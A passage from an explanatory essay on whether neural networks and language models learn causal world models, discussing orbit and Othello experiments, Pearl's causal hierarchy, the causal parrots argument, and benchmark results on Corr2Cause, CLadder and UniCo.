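where $a_t$ is the acceleration. If each observed position has an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction has an error variance of about $4\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 5\sigma^2$. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages most of the noise away. Training that rewards only accurate prediction will therefore favour the ellipse, and more data of the same kind gives no reason to switch.

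The two descriptions lead to different predictions under intervention. If a passing object suddenly changed a planet's velocity, a network that used the last two positions could predict the new motion correctly once both positions came from after the change. A network that fitted an ellipse to the whole history would make errors because its fit would include positions from the old orbit. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to generalise better to unfamiliar conditions for this kind of reason, but they didn't test it.

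Othello networks show a milder version of the same thing. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Training on legal moves does little to correct such errors. They are also compatible with the linear probes' high accuracy. If a probe is right about 99.6% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right only 77% of the time.

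They also fine-tuned networks on sets of 100 examples, in which each board had an arbitrary label. The networks were worse at separating two boards that allowed the same moves than two that allowed different ones. They conclude that the networks don't rely on the board when learning new tasks. Their other results are more favourable. In identifying which player has more discs, a pretrained transformer scored 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Pretraining had evidently taught it a good deal about the board that was useful for a new task.

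So Othello-GPT can have an internal representation of the board that controls its moves, while an orbit model lacks Newton's law. Predicting legal moves in random games requires tracking most of the board, because almost any disc may matter soon, whereas undisturbed orbits can be predicted without representing the force. This also fits the theorem about general agents, which guarantees a world model only for systems that succeed at a wide range of goals. The shortest-route taxi model clearly did not meet that condition.

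The orbit experiments give some support to each side of the dispute over scale. A standard transformer learned to represent the force without being given the law of gravity, but only after researchers restricted it to the two most recent positions. That restriction builds in a general assumption about how causes work, that the next state depends only on the recent past. It resembles the assumptions about mechanisms that Schölkopf and colleagues wanted to build in.

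## Causal knowledge learned from text

The networks trained on orbits were given only the planets' positions, but a language model's training data can also include a textbook that states Newton's law. Lampinen and colleagues pointed out that text also describes interventions and their results. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) gives an example from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which Alice drinks from a bottle, shrinks, and then works out what eating a cake might do for her.

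### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The sunny city's ice cream sales give a different answer at each level:

| Level | Question | Notation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is a person seen without shorts to buy ice cream? | $P(Y=1 \mid X=0)$ | 0.38 |
| Intervention | How likely is a purchase if someone takes people's shorts away? | $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0))$ | 0.68 |
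| Counterfactual | This person wore shorts and bought ice cream. Would they have bought it without the shorts? | $P(Y_{X=0}=1 \mid X=1, Y=1)$ | 1 |

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that most machine learning works at the level of association. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, data from one level generally can't answer questions at a higher level without further causal assumptions. Pearl argued in 2018 that networks trained to predict passive observations therefore can't get beyond association, and later wrote of foundation models: "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever."

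### The causal parrots argument

Willig and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the training text may itself contain the causal assumptions that the theorem requires. This could allow a model to learn about interventions through scale alone, which the theorem seems to rule out. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues developed this point into an argument about what language models know.

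Their example is a real correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates. National wealth presumably drives both. In their simplified version, wealth and two unrelated factors are fair coin tosses. A country eats a lot of chocolate ($X=1$) if wealth and one of the factors come up heads, and it has many laureates ($Y=1$) if wealth and the other factor do. Then

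$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Someone who had only the records of chocolate and laureates would answer one half. But someone who had also read an article stating that wealth explains both would know that chocolate has no effect, and would answer one quarter, the overall share of countries with many laureates. A language model can learn to give this second answer just by learning which words tend to follow the question.

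Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because its training text contained the fact and repeating it lowered the training error. On this view, the model is a "causal parrot" that would repeat a false causal claim as readily as a true one.

The conjecture is hard to test because, according to Zečević and colleagues, proving it would require finding the sentences behind each answer, which is close to infeasible. They therefore tested only whether models answered correctly. Their conclusion that such a model is not causal also depends on a distinction between knowing a causal fact and understanding it. Willig and colleagues call that distinction unresolved even for people, who usually recall that temperature falls with altitude rather than consulting measurements.

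### Questions that recall can't answer

A model can answer "Does altitude affect temperature?" from memory. Invented variables remove that option. Here is a question built from three nonsense words that Zečević and colleagues used:

> Quab is present 80% of the time. It raises the chance of Blaong from 10% to 90%, and the chance of Wahrg from 20% to 80%. Blaong has no effect on Wahrg. If someone forces Blaong to occur, how likely is Wahrg?

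This problem has the same structure as the ice cream problem, with new names. A model has to use the graph to get the correct answer, 0.68. If it treats the forced Blaong as an observation, it will answer 0.78.

A model could have learned the method from a statistics textbook, but a method that works on any graph is most of what people want from causal reasoning. It goes well beyond repeating facts about particular variables. Zečević and colleagues remark that children, too, sometimes follow a mathematical procedure without understanding it.

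Their own questions were easier. One asked whether Quab causes Wahrg, given that Quab causes Blaong and Blaong causes Wahrg. Of the six questions that used only invented words, GPT-3 answered none correctly and GPT-4 answered all six correctly. So there was already some evidence in 2023 against the strict version of the parrot argument.

Much early research tested something closer to recall than to causal reasoning. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Kıcıman and colleagues evaluated language models in 2023 on causal discovery, counterfactual reasoning and the causes of events. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) objected that such studies treat the model as a knowledge base, so the results depend on what its training text covered. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) supports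 this objection. The four models it tested did steadily worse on causal questions as the source texts got newer, although the newer questions may also have been harder in other ways.

### Corr2Cause

Jin and colleagues built a test, Corr2Cause, that uses only letters as variables. Each question lists every correlation and independence among two to six variables, states that no others are involved, and proposes a causal relation. The proposal is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list. For example:

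- A and B each correlate with C, but A is independent of B. Only one graph fits, in which A and B both cause C, so "A directly causes C" is valid.
- All three correlate, but A is independent of B given C. Three graphs fit, and in one of them C causes both A and B, so "A directly causes C" is invalid.

About 19% of the dataset's 207,972 proposals are valid, so a model could reach about 81% accuracy by rejecting every proposal. Researchers therefore report F1, which is high only if a model accepts most of the valid proposals and few invalid ones.

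| Model | Help given | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | None | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Method described in one prompt | 64.6 |
| o3-mini (2025) | Method described in one prompt | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Method split into four prompts | 79.8 |
| o3-mini (2025) | Method split into four prompts | 83.8 |

The 2025 scores come from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025). Its prompts described a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs, so the models had to carry out a method but not devise one. That makes the comparison with GPT-4 uneven, though following the algorithm correctly on new lists of correlations requires more than recall.

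Models fine-tuned on the benchmark scored high, but their scores dropped when researchers reworded the questions. RoBERTa's score fell from 94.7 to 55.5. It had learned to use the phrasing as a shortcut, much as an image classifier can learn to identify an object by its background.

### CLadder and its shortcuts

Jin also led the team behind CLadder (2023), the best-known test of all three of Pearl's levels. A program picks a causal graph, a type of question and some probabilities, then writes a short story ending in a yes-or-no question. *CRAwDAD* (2025) gives examples about students, such as whether making them drink coffee before an exam would improve their scores. Of CLadder's 10,112 questions, 3,160 concern association, 3,160 intervention and 3,792 counterfactuals. Some versions use nonsense words or causal links that contradict common sense, such as ear shape affecting tar in the lungs.

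Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same program. They tested language models on them, along with a random forest, a simple classifier that saw only surface features such as the question's length, certain words and a few of the probabilities:

| Model | All questions | Counterfactuals without randomness |
|---|---|---|
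| Random forest trained on CLadder | 86.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5, answering directly | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first | 93.5% | 93.4% |

The random forest's overall score shows that many CLadder questions can be answered with shortcuts. Comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many questions about a treatment's effect. In one question type, the correct answer depends only on whether the question contains the word "not". When Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities that the calculation requires, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's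 patterns from copies of the benchmark in their training data.

The deletions show that CLadder is a poor test of whether a model uses a graph, but the models may still be able to use one. Without a confounder, the effect of an intervention equals the difference between two observed probabilities, so a model that assumes no confounding will often be right. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* found that 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions from its own unfiltered generator could be answered by a simpler method of this kind. A model can also guess the missing parts of everyday stories.

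The results in the right-hand column of the table count against Clarke and colleagues' explanation. On counterfactuals without randomness, the surface features didn't help the random forest, yet both reasoning models got more than 93% right. A language model might have picked up subtler patterns than a random forest can. But if the models relied mainly on memorised patterns, reasoning before answering would be unlikely to raise GPT-5.5's score by 24 points. GPT-5.5 also scored 95.2% on the questions that contradict common sense, so it wasn't simply recalling facts about the world.

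Clarke and colleagues' other main evidence is that every language model they had not fine-tuned, including GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 50%, or chance, on a similar test called CounterBench. That score probably understates the models' ability, because *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* reports 67.6% on CounterBench for Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. Clarke and colleagues asked the commercial models for one-word answers, which may explain the difference. Their random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CLadder's surface patterns evidently help on that test too. Language models that relied on the same patterns should therefore have scored above chance.

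The evidence of brittleness is more convincing. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong. The model was apparently answering without extended reasoning. Using extended reasoning raised its accuracy on that type of question from 74.9% to 99.1%, so it may also make the model less sensitive to small changes in wording.

### Harder questions and causal training

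*Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* introduced a broader test, UniCo, with 18 types of question across the three levels. Most require calculating a probability, so guessing yes or no doesn't help. The question generator also filters out many questions that can be answered in a simpler way. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini averaged 46.1%, with 58% on the average effect of a treatment and 36% on counterfactual probabilities. The paper did not test OpenAI's larger models, so these scores don't establish an upper limit.

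The paper also compared scale with explicit causal training:

| Model | Average on UniCo |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 66,603 causal questions | 53.0% |

Training on causal questions helped much more than making the model four times larger. Part of the gain came from practising the same kinds of question, but some transferred. The fine-tuned model's F1 on Corr2Cause rose from 33.0 to 42.5, and its accuracy on CLadder rose from 74.9% to 81.0%. The researchers had to write structural causal models to produce the training questions, much as CausalPFN's developers did, although the network has no built-in graph.

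All these tests supply the information needed for an answer, whereas a scientist usually has to collect it. In *CausaLab*, models that chose their own interventions often stopped before they had ruled out the alternatives. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports better results from agents that combine a language model with an external procedure for updating beliefs as evidence arrives. Such an agent, using GLM-5.1 without fine-tuning, reached an F1 of 93.2 on Corr2Cause. On larger problems (7 to 24 variables), the strongest language models scored 81 to 82 and the weakest 53 to 56. The quality of the language model clearly matters, but the paper credits the gain to the external procedure, which is an explicit causal method added to a pretrained model.

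### Looking for the graph inside

A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Butkus and Kriegeskorte therefore trained a small transformer on text from known causal systems and looked inside. Each system had four variables and linear equations with weights of −1, 0 or 1, where a weight of 0 between two variables means no direct link. This gives 59,049 possible systems, each with its own four-letter name. The training text, in a made-up language, contained two kinds of string:

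- Data strings named a system, sometimes set one or two variables from outside, and listed noisy values for the variables.
- Inference strings gave the correct answers to counterfactual questions about a system.

For 1,000 of the systems, the network was trained only on data strings. Its estimates for counterfactual questions about these systems were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.24 for always giving the average answer. It can't have memorised these answers, because they never appeared in training. It must have combined what it learned about each system from the data strings with a method of inference learned on other systems. This is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained on prediction can only repeat causal facts from its training data.

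Linear probes could partly recover the equations from the network's activations. At the best layer for each weight, they identified one of the ten weights perfectly and the others 50% to 77% of the time, where chance is 33%. Butkus and Kriegeskorte then edited the activations so that the probe decoded a link between two unlinked variables. The network's answers changed to match the altered system.

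The edit suggests that the answers depend on the represented graph, but the short version of the paper shows only one example, at an early layer where the probe identified that weight only about 40% of the time. The training text was also unusually helpful, because it marked every intervention and used randomly chosen values, as a well-run experiment would, while ordinary writing does neither consistently.

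Evidence from less artificial data is weaker. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, studied networks trained on real games of Othello and chess. A network's attention pattern shows how it relates earlier moves to each other. On sequences of random moves, a network was more likely to predict a legal next move when this pattern implied a clear causal structure. This result is a correlation, whereas editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. Neither study edited a causal graph inside a large pretrained language model, so it remains open whether such a model's correct answers depend on one.

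The order in which text presents causes and effects may also limit what models learn from predicting it. *CausalNTP* (2026) studied networks trained on lists of variables, some with causes before effects and some in other orders. Ordinary next-token training was not enough to produce a predictor that relies only on direct causes with either kind of list, and accuracy fell when the order changed between training and use. The paper proposes training the network to make the same prediction from a jumbled list as the correctly ordered list would support. In theory, the simplest network that meets this objective uses only the direct causes, but training it this way requires knowing the causal order.
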